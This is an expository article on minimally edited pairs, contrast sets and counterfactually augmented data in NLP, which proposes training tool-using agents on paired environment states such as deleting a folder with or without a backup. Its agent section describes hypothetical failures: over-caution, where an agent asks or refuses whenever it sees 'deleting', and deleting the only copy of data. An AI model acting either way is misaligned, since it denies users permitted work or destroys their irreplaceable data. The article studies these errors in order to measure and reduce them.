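# Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets as precedents for training agents on paired environment states

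## Minimally edited pairs, spurious features and agents that act on a state

A minimally edited pair is two nearly identical examples with different correct answers. In natural language processing, the examples are texts and the answer is usually a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. From 2019 onwards, researchers collected thousands of these pairs by changing a few words of an existing example so that a different label became correct. Some trained models on the pairs, hoping to stop the models from guessing labels from superficial clues, while others used the pairs only to test how much models guessed this way.

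The same construction applies to tool-using agents, a newer kind of system in which a language model carries out tasks by calling software tools, for instance to read files, send messages or delete folders. The edit changes the state of the environment, meaning the facts that hold in the computer system when the agent acts, and so changes which action the agent should take.

### The datasets and two shortcuts

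Most of the text experiments used a handful of public datasets. Those on sentiment, the task of telling a favourable text from an unfavourable one, usually used IMDb, officially Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*. It has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative.

In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether, if the premise is true, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs built around image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced SNLI's successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), which covers ten genres of written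 and spoken English. Only five of the ten appear in the training data, so one of its two test sets consists of genres the model hasn't been trained on. BoolQ is a set of yes/no reading questions that people had asked unprompted. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that always giving the more common answer scores 62% on it, while human annotators score 90%.

For both inference datasets, crowd workers (people doing small paid tasks online) saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. This process left clues to the label in the hypotheses. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time. It got 67% right on SNLI and 52 to 54% on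 MultiNLI.

To contradict a caption, the writers often used "nobody" or "never", or described somebody as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. To write an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The worked example in the SNLI instructions did the same, turning two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Models that also saw the premise seem to have benefited from these patterns too. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained on SNLI scored 93.4% on the test pairs the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may only mean that the second group is harder, but difficulty probably doesn't explain all 20 points.

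*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same problem in newer data, with high hypothesis-only accuracy on inference examples written by large language models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that the top clues to contradiction in SNLI are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

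A second shortcut comes from film reviews. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) trained a linear classifier on about 1,700 IMDb reviews. A linear classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review, although the word only names a genre. A classifier with that weight therefore gives a rave review of a good horror film a more negative score because it contains the word.

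### Robust and spurious features

A feature is any part or property of the input that a model can use. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, distinguish robust features from spurious ones. A robust feature has the same relation to the correct label across data sources, while a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In a review, "mind-numbing" is about as robust as a single word gets, while "horror" is spurious. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart with an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which poses the same task on data from another source, such as restaurant reviews for a model that learned sentiment from film reviews. An ordinary test set doesn't work for this because it comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same coincidences.

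Kaushik and colleagues instead give a causal account, in which an association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and no causal path connects the feature with the label. This suggests testing a feature by changing it and seeing whether the label still applies. For example, a scathing review is still scathing after "horror" is replaced with "romance". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses this account alongside a stricter one, in which every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label counts as spurious.

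*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary to it but not sufficient, such as negation. A "not" in the hypothesis often does make the sentence false, but its presence alone doesn't determine the label. A model can therefore safely ignore the director's name, but it has to use the "not" without treating it as sufficient.

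### Counterfactually augmented data and contrast sets

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is training data that combines original examples with versions minimally edited so that a different label becomes correct. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make the edits, telling them to fit the text to the new label, keep it coherent and change nothing else.

An example shows why this should help. Suppose 100 reviews in a training set contain the word "horror" and 80 of them are negative. Editors reverse the verdict in each review but leave the genre alone, since it has no bearing on the verdict. The edited versions also contain "horror", but now 80 are positive and 20 are negative. In the combined set, the word appears in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews, so it no longer predicts the verdict. Training on the edited half alone would be no better than training on the original, because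 it teaches the opposite false association. Kaushik and colleagues found that their classifiers gave "horror" a large weight after training on either half alone, but not after training on both.

An edit type is the kind of change used to flip a label. Joshi and He distinguish six, including adding or removing a negation and changing a number. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman standing beside her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis that the two children are "eating something" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns the hypothesis into a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three", which is a different type of edit.

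Adding edited examples also makes the dataset bigger, and more data tends to help regardless of its content. A fair comparison therefore needs a size-matched baseline, which is a model trained on the same total number of examples, all of them unedited. If the training set contains 1,700 reviews and an edited version of each, the baseline is trained on 3,400 unedited reviews.

A contrast set is the testing counterpart: a test example together with small, usually label-changing edits of it, written by experts to show where the correct decision changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, define it through distance. Take a test example *x*, some measure of distance *d* between inputs, and a small threshold *ε*. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels:

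{(*x′*, *y′*) : *d*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε*}

A contrast set is any sample from that set, usually chosen so that *y′* differs from the label of *x*. Nobody has a good formula for the distance *d* between sentences, so in practice the experts judge which sentences are close enough to *x*.

The matching score is contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every member right. One of the paper's examples pairs two photographs with a true sentence about two chow dogs. Three edited versions of the sentence change the dogs to cats, make them three, or give them different colours, and all three versions are false. A model that answers "true" to the original and to one edited version, and "false" to the other two, has 75% accuracy on the set, but the set counts as a failure for consistency. On all ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues tried, then-current models scored lower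 on the contrast sets than on the original tests.

Other edits leave the label unchanged and teach a model what to ignore, whereas label-flipping edits teach it what to respond to. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, used both kinds on images. They altered the region that shows the object, so that the old label no longer applied, and altered the background, which left the label correct.

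Adversarial examples are label-preserving edits found by searching for changes that make a particular model switch its answer. Gardner and colleagues call them "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. An adversarial example reveals that a model reacts to a change that does not matter, while contrast sets test whether a model fails to react to changes that do. Experts also write contrast sets without looking at any model's output, so the sets are not tailored to a particular model.

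### Minimal pairs and Winograd schemas

The idea is much older than machine learning. Linguists use minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound, to find out which sounds a language treats as distinct. "Let" and "lit" mean different things in English, so English speakers must be hearing two vowels rather than two pronunciations of one. Gardner and colleagues trace the term "minimal pair" to the linguist Kenneth Pike in 1946.

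Winograd schemas applied the method to testing machines. They are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example, and Hector Levesque proposed a whole test of them in 2010. The best-known schema appears in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern. A trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer to the suitcase. Only the replaced word, which they call the special word, can account for the difference.

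*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that any clue that does not depend on the special word points to the same answer in both sentences of a pair, so it is wrong in one of them. A rule such as "choose the noun mentioned last" therefore gets half the answers right on average when one sentence is picked at random from each pair. The same rule scores zero under contrast consistency, which counts a pair only if both answers are right.

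Levesque and colleagues saw early that the edit in a minimally edited pair can reveal the answer by itself. In one schema they rejected, women stopped taking pills because "they" were either pregnant or carcinogenic. The answer changes with the edit, as it should, but only the women can be pregnant and only the pills can be carcinogenic, so a program can solve both versions from word associations without using the rest of the sentence.

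No system did much better than chance on carefully written schemas at a competition in 2016, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard collection. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that solving schemas does not show that a system has common sense. Pairs can rule out shortcuts that ignore the edited word, but a model that uses the word may still not reason about it as a person would.

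### From text pairs to state pairs

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Free up some disk space by deleting the folder *survey_2023*." The agent has tools to list files, look up backups, delete folders and send the user a question. In one version of the task, a verified backup of the folder exists, and the agent should delete the folder. In the other version, the folder is the only copy, and the agent should ask first. The instruction, the tools and the folder's contents are the same in both.

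This is a state pair, meaning two agent tasks with the same instruction and tools whose environment states differ in one fact that changes the correct action. The state factor is the kind of fact that differs, which here is whether a backup exists. Other state factors might be whether a colleague is still using the folder or whether the user owns it. The parts of a text pair and a state pair correspond as follows.

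| | Text pair (inference) | State pair (deletion) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Premise and hypothesis | Instruction, tools and state of the system |
| Edit | "Eating" becomes "drinking" | The verified backup is absent |
| Label | Entailment becomes contradiction | "Delete" becomes "ask first" |
| Shortcut | "Nobody" in the hypothesis, so contradiction | "Deleting" in the instruction, so ask |

The last row shows why pairs are needed. If most of the deletion tasks in an agent's training data involve irreplaceable files, the agent can do well in training by asking whenever it sees the word "deleting", without ever looking for a backup. It will then also ask about folders that are safe to remove. This is over-caution, which means refusing, stopping or asking when the state makes the action safe and permitted. An agent that always obeys makes the opposite mistake and deletes the only copy. Like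 the rule about the last noun, each of these fixed policies gets only one member of the pair right. State-contrastive training means training an agent on state pairs so that its action depends on the fact that differs between them.

Agents can exploit a loophole like the pregnant-pills one. If every dangerous state contains a file named *ONLY_COPY_DO_NOT_DELETE*, an agent can pass by matching the file name.

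The label also depends more on judgement than it does in the pizza example, where anyone can see that eating is not drinking. The view that an agent should ask before deleting the only copy rests on an assumption about the user, who ordered the deletion and may already know that no backup exists. The example assumes that the user has not said whether they know this, and that being asked is a small inconvenience compared with losing the data.

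### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

What makes the two states so different is whether anyone can undo the deletion. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agent actions on this basis, borrowing from the way database designers handle long transactions. Leaving aside actions that only read, such as opening a file, there are three classes:

- An action is **reversible** if some second action restores the earlier state exactly. Setting a flag is reversible, because the agent can unset it.
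- It is **compensable** if no exact inverse exists but a further action leads to an acceptable state. An agent cannot unsend an email, though it can send a correction, and it can cancel a booked ticket for a fee.
- It is **irreversible** if no compensation exists or the cost of it is prohibitive, as with a settled payment.

Zhai and colleagues assign a class to each action and compute how adaptable a task is from its list of tools, before the agent acts. Their own examples, however, classify creating and deleting a file as "reversible" and deleting unique data without a backup as "irreversible". In the running example, the agent would issue the same command in both states. With a complete and current backup, the deletion is reversible. With a backup from last month, it is compensable at best, since a restore recovers most of the work but not all of it. With no backup, it is irreversible.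 The class depends on the state as well as the action, so a permanent tag on the delete tool would be wrong in some of the states where an agent uses it.

Other research defines reversibility relative to the state in which the agent acts. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), a learning agent keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, how likely it is to get back to that state within a fixed number of steps after taking that action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) also includes the cost of undoing the action. In its example, a shopping agent has placed an order and wants to get back to the point where the item was in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, at a cost of 3 units. If the order has shipped, the agent must first return the item, which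 costs 10 units, for a total of 12.

Recovery takes that much effort when all goes well, but the item may sell out while the agent is trying to put it back in the cart. The agent then has to search again, possibly many times, so the worst-case effort has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent may need human approval before any action whose worst-case recovery effort has no acceptable limit. That rule covers deleting the only copy of a folder, but not deleting a folder with a verified backup that is easy to restore.

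## Contrast sets as a test of what a model has learned

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training data, so whatever is missing from one is usually missing from the other. A model that relies on the absence can do so without lowering its test score. Gardner and colleagues call these absences systematic gaps. In SNLI, for instance, the words "sleeping" and "cat" almost never appear in the entailment examples in either the training or the test data.

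The questions in DROP, a dataset about Wikipedia paragraphs, are meant to require counting, sorting or arithmetic, but a model can answer a fair number of them without that reasoning if it has learned two patterns in the data. The most common answer to the "how many" questions is 2, and questions about the order of events tend to follow the order in which the paragraph mentions them.

More data from the same process would have the same gaps, and nobody can fill all of them by hand. Gardner and colleagues propose examining a few small regions closely instead. They illustrate this with points on a plane. The true border between two classes is winding, but the collected points miss most of its bends, so a much simpler line separates the classes in both the training and test data. Adding a few points close to one test point, on both sides of the true border, shows that the line is wrong there.

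### Scoring whole sets

For a model *f* and *N* contrast sets, the formula for contrast consistency is:

consistency = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∏ **1**[*f*(*x′*) = *y′*]

The product runs over all members (*x′*, *y′*) of *C*(*xᵢ*), the contrast set around the test example *xᵢ*. The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer makes the product zero. In the experiments, the original test example counts as a member of its set.

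The folder-deletion task shows why joint scoring matters. A test with 100 state pairs would have 200 tasks, since each pair includes one state with a verified backup and one without.

| What the agent does | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 50% | 0% |
| Always asks | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Checks for a backup in 60 pairs, deletes without checking in 40 | 80% | 60% |
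| Checks in all pairs, but reads the result the wrong way round in 20 | 80% | 80% |

The first three agents have the same accuracy, and so do the last two. But the fourth agent destroys 40 irreplaceable folders, while the fifth destroys 20 and asks 20 unnecessary questions. A pair with one right answer counts half toward accuracy and not at all toward consistency, so the share of pairs that an agent got half right is twice the difference between its accuracy and its consistency. That share is 40% for the fourth agent and zero for the fifth.

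Real classifiers differ in the same way. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Some pairs contrast a slur against a woman with a sentence condemning the same slur. Two of their simple classifiers had the same accuracy on the whole test, 76.7%, but one got 62.6% of the pairs entirely right and the other 52.8%. A frontier language model scored 100% on everything, but the same model wrote the test, so its score is better evidence that the labels are sound than that the problem is solved.

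Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because a model must get every example in a set right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, passes 81% of pairs and 66% of sets of four. A low consistency score on large sets is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model uses a shortcut, and scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

### Who writes the edits

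Gardner and colleagues wanted a dataset's creators to write its contrast sets, and in most cases they did. The creators first list the phenomena that the dataset should test, then pick examples from the test set and use the list to guide their edits. Crowd workers would need to understand the dataset's purpose just as well, which is hard to convey in instructions. Automatic rules can produce paraphrases, but a program that reliably changes the correct answer would usually have to be able to do the task already.

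The editors did not look at model outputs, because examples chosen to make one model fail may be easy for a later model with different quirks. Gardner and colleagues thought it was acceptable to try a model on a few early edits to see which phenomena were worth the effort, but not while writing the rest. They also wanted the edits to stay within the intended scope of the original test, since a contrast set that introduces new challenges no longer measures the same ability.

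For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours for a thousand examples. The grammar examples took about 15 minutes each, because few sentences allowed the right kind of edit, the new phrase had to sound natural, and the editor had to redo the grammatical annotation. Long texts were also slow to edit. Three people spent about 70 hours in total writing and checking edits of 588 film reviews, or about seven minutes a review.

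Language models could now do this work for much less money, but the resulting tests tend to be easier. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for DROP and for a dataset on negation. Researchers who compared the generated versions with the human originals often preferred the generated ones, probably because they were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely. Most models also did better on the generated versions. On DROP edits that add a step of reasoning, GPT-4o's consistency was 34% with the human versions and 60% with the generated ones. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which did worse on the generated negation data.

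Using a language model only to check the labels causes a similar problem. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tried this on English and Quebec French sentence pairs that had human judgements. Among the pairs whose labels people supported, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on those the checking model flagged as faulty than on those it accepted. Discarding the flagged pairs thus removes items that people get right and models get wrong, which are the ones a contrast set is meant to find.

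For some tasks, an experiment can determine the correct label. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can predict which of three candidate set-ups for training a neural network will do best on a given dataset. Its paired version keeps a pair of datasets only if one candidate wins ten times out of ten on each dataset and the two winners differ. For one family of datasets, none of the 13,169 sampled pairs met this standard, so changing the data does not guarantee a different answer.

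### Results on ten datasets

Gardner and colleagues tested one model per dataset, each at or near the best available at the time. Most were built on BERT or similar pretrained language models from 2018 and 2019, then trained further on the dataset's training data.

| Dataset and task | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photographs? | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
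| IMDb: is a review positive or negative? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM: is an argument for or against a claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: counting and arithmetic over a paragraph | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
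| Quoref: whom or what does an expression refer to? | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a described cause to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often do things happen? | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

All figures are percentages, but the metrics differ slightly. DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, whereas ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match. The drops range from 4.6 points on PERSPECTRUM to 25.7 on DROP. Since the datasets also differ in size, model and style of edit, the ranking of the drops doesn't mean much.

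The parsing result is the most informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The three scores imply that, of 150 such pairs, the parser got both sentences right in 26, exactly one right in 114 and neither right in 10. Each sentence has only two sensible choices, so the parser must usually have made the same choice both times, whatever came after "with". It had a fixed preference for each combination of words, much like the agent that always deletes.

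The same type of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, which contains too few sentences of this kind to reveal the weakness. But these sentences were harder than average even before editing. The parser scored 64.7% on the originals, compared with about 79% for prepositions in general.

In a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step, 53.2 when it reversed part of the question (for example, from "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Changing the order of events breaks a known pattern in DROP, whose questions tend to follow the order of the paragraph. The lowest score being on these edits is consistent with the model having learned that pattern, although event order may also just be difficult.

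### Are the edited examples simply harder?

A model's lower score on the edited examples would prove little if people did worse on them too. Gardner and colleagues checked for this on four datasets. They answered at least 100 original examples and an edited version of each, and nobody answered examples they had written.

On the IMDb contrast set, people scored 0.4 points lower than on the original test set, while the model scored 9.6 points lower. The drops were 1.2 points for people and 4.6 for the model on PERSPECTRUM, and 3.0 and 15.2 on ROPES. Extra difficulty therefore explains little of the model's drop on these three datasets. Quoref is less clear, since people dropped 6.8 points and the model 15.1, so harder or noisier examples may account for nearly half of the model's drop. The human test left out DROP, MC-TACO and parsing, which had the three largest drops, and the people who took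 it were experts who knew the project.

### What a pass does not show

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". If the labels are right, one wrong answer shows that the model's decision boundary is in the wrong place near that example, but a perfect score doesn't show that the boundary is right, because experts can label only a few of the many nearby inputs. For example, an agent might delete a folder when there is a verified backup and ask when there is none, but still make the wrong choice when the backup is a month old. Consistency is therefore an upper bound on how well the model's boundary matches the true one around the test examples.

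The bound is looser if the model has trained on similar edits, because it may have learned the editors' habits, so Gardner and colleagues did not train their models on contrast sets. Neither contrast sets nor ordinary test sets can prove that a model has learned the right rule, but contrast sets are better at showing when it hasn't.

### Re-tests on later models

The gap on film reviews had nearly closed by 2023. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the best of them labelled 95.7% of the edited IMDb reviews correctly. BERT had scored 84.2%, and people 93.9%. On the BoolQ contrast set, the best result was 79.3%, still about ten points below the same model's score on the ordinary test.

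They also ran most of the text contrast sets on Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on the training data for all of the original tasks. Its consistency was well above the 2020 figures on IMDb, Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO, but was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores were better, but without a matching gain in consistency. Prompting the model to reason step by step did not raise its consistency on any dataset.

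In 2025, Gill and colleagues reused the DROP contrast set to test Llama-3.3-70B and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They also used CondaQA, the negation dataset mentioned above, which asks the same question about a passage and three edited versions of it. For example, one question asks whether a man could use his guitar after a fire. In the original passage, the fire destroys nearly all of his possessions "with the exception of a guitar and an automobile", and in an edited version only the automobile survives. For comparison, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists the CondaQA scores of RoBERTa-large, a model of the BERT generation.

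| | DROP, F1 | DROP, consistency | CondaQA, accuracy | CondaQA, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-generation model | 79.9 | 39.0 | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.9 | 35.5 | 78.8 | 48.5 |
| o3-mini | 84.3 | 53.5 | 72.4 | 45.9 |
| People | 96.4 | not measured | 91.9 | 81.6 |

The comparison is rough because the older models had trained on each dataset, while the newer ones had at most a few examples in the prompt, and the CondaQA scores come from different portions of the data. Some of the DROP failures may also be due to formatting, since an answer counts towards consistency only if its F1 is above 0.8, and a correct answer with extra words can fall below that. Even so, o3-mini improved on the 2020 model more in consistency (14.5 points) than in F1 (4.4 points). The CondaQA results are still more than 30 points below human consistency.

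Nobody seems to have published a re-run of the ten original contrast sets on the strongest models of 2026. The o3-mini version in this test dates from January 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the best ones would probably score far higher. But a high score would be hard to interpret, because the sets have been online since 2020 and the models may have seen the answers in training.

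A newer test, *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to logic puzzles, using 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles, written to have different answers from the originals. The leading models solved nearly all of the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. They often gave the answer to the original puzzle. Some variants are trick questions. In one, a dog crosses a river without getting any fur wet, on a day too hot for the river to be frozen, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald. A few of the failures may therefore be reasonable objections to the puzzle.

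*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 350 families of reworded logic questions. GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the base questions right but was consistent across the whole family in only 86.6% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini was equally accurate on the base questions but consistent in only 60.3% of cases, which rose to 85.4% with its reasoning mode on. The older o4-mini was consistent in 96.9%. The rewordings include changes that preserve meaning, such as active to passive voice, so these scores mostly measure whether a model ignores irrelevant changes in wording.

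Negation tests the opposite ability, which is to change an answer when the question's meaning changes. If a model gives the same name when asked who wrote a book and who did not write it, at least one of its answers must be wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on only 48.0% of negated questions, averaged over six datasets. Gemma 3-27B, an open model with lower accuracy on the original questions, changed its answer on 62.6%.

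## Training on edited pairs against equal amounts of ordinary data

If contrast sets reveal where a model fails, training on the same kind of examples might correct those failures. Three studies from 2020 tested this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found clear gains, one found none, and one found that whether the training helps depends on how much an edit costs.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The easiest baseline to beat is a model trained only on the original examples, often called the seeds. A size-matched baseline, trained on as many ordinary examples as there are seeds and edits combined, is harder to beat. A cost-matched baseline is trained on as many ordinary examples as the same money would buy, so it matches the size-matched one only if an edit costs as much as a new example.

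### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. The final datasets contain edits by 518 of the 713 people who took part.

For the film-review part, the researchers selected 2,500 IMDb reviews, half of them positive, after excluding the longest fifth of the collection to keep the editing manageable. Two workers edited each review, with instructions to make only "a small number of changes". Over four weeks, the researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%, as spam or because the verdict had not changed. They kept one edited version of each review, chosen at random, and dropped 60 reviews for which neither version was acceptable. That left 1,707 pairs for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing.

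Some editors changed a rating from 3 stars to 8, and others put words of praise in quotation marks to make them sarcastic. There was usually more than one way to reverse a review's verdict. When two people edited the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. In pilot tests, a review took about five minutes to edit and an inference sentence about four. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and collecting all the data cost $10,778.

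The researchers then trained five kinds of model. A support vector machine (SVM) and a naive Bayes classifier used word counts. The SVM is the linear classifier that associated "horror" with bad reviews. They trained a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes text in order, only on the reviews, whereas ELMo and BERT had already been trained on large amounts of other text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
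|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

After training on original reviews, the SVM did no better than chance on edited ones. An edited review keeps most of its words, and a classifier that adds up word weights still counts the unchanged words towards the original label. BERT's accuracy was 5.2 points lower on edited reviews than on originals, which is about 25 more mistakes in 488 reviews. Training on eleven times as many original reviews raised the SVM's accuracy on edited reviews by less than 10 points. BERT trained on 19,000 original reviews also scored lower on edited reviews than BERT trained on 1,700 pairs.

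That comparison favours CAD, however, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, and their edits are recognisable. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals, it was right 77.3% of the time. On the original, unedited test reviews, BERT scored 1.7 points lower with CAD than with the size-matched baseline and the SVM scored 1.4 points lower, while the other three models scored higher.

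The better evidence comes from Amazon and Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. Each cell below gives accuracy after training on 3,400 ordinary reviews, then after training on 1,700 original reviews and their edited versions.

| OOD test | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 → 77.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 → 66.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
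| Yelp | 81.8 → 87.6 | 77.5 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

CAD did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was ELMo on Amazon, which lost 0.7 points. The gains can't be explained by familiarity with the editors' habits, since nobody had edited these test texts, or by extra data, since the baseline had the same number of reviews. The table gives one figure per model, with no spread across repeated runs. The 15 comparisons are also not independent, because they all use the same edited reviews. Even so, gains this large and consistent are unlikely to be due to chance.

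Equal amounts of edited and ordinary data do not cost the same, though. Each edit costs $0.65, while an ordinary IMDb review costs almost nothing because its star rating supplies the label. The natural baseline at equal cost is the model trained on 19,000 original reviews, but Kaushik and colleagues give no out-of-distribution results for it.

### Inference without an OOD test

For natural language inference, the same researchers had workers edit SNLI pairs to fit each of the two other labels, rewriting only the hypothesis in one task and only the premise in the other. Each original pair therefore gained four edited versions. Three other workers checked each label, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set had 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 edited ones, or about 8,300 in total.

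| BERT's training pairs | Ordinary SNLI test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 with edits (CAD) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 ordinary | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 ordinary | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

*Accuracy in per cent.*

CAD has a 20-point lead on edited premises because it weakens the shortcut of predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. When only the premise changes, the same hypothesis appears with different labels. A Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on the ordinary test after training on ordinary pairs, and 44.0% after training on CAD. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.7%.

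Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether this made the models better at inference in general. All their inference test pairs came from SNLI, either unchanged or edited by the same process as the training pairs. On the only test without edits, models trained on CAD scored 4.3 points lower than those trained on ordinary data.

### The same pairs tested on MultiNLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing equal-size comparison. They trained RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, separately on the 8,300 CAD pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 seeds. They drew the ordinary pairs five times to reduce the influence of any one sample, and did 20 training runs in each round with randomly chosen settings. They tested OOD performance on the 20,000 pairs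 in the MNLI validation set.

The CAD models beat those trained on the seeds, but they did no better than the size-matched baseline. If the experiment had compared them only with the seed-trained models, CAD would have appeared to help.

Joshi and He made the same comparison with two models. BERT scored 59.7% on MNLI after training on ordinary pairs and 60.2% after training on CAD, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored lower with CAD (70.0%) than with ordinary pairs (73.8%). When they varied the amount of data, they found that CAD had an advantage only below about 2,000 examples.

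Huang and colleagues also tested models on two collections of diagnostic examples, which target particular skills such as handling antonyms, numbers or logic. CAD and the size-matched baseline were similar on most of them. On the negation test, which adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, CAD did worse than both the baseline and the seeds. The phrase doesn't change whether the hypothesis is true, so the test exposes models that treat a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He report 57.5% on this test with ordinary pairs and 49.6% with CAD.

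People don't write sentences like that, so the score is a poor measure of everyday performance. The comparison with the seeds is still worrying because the CAD set contains all of them. If a model does worse with the larger set, something in the edits has probably misled it. Huang and colleagues suspected that the editors had strengthened SNLI's existing link between negation and contradiction.

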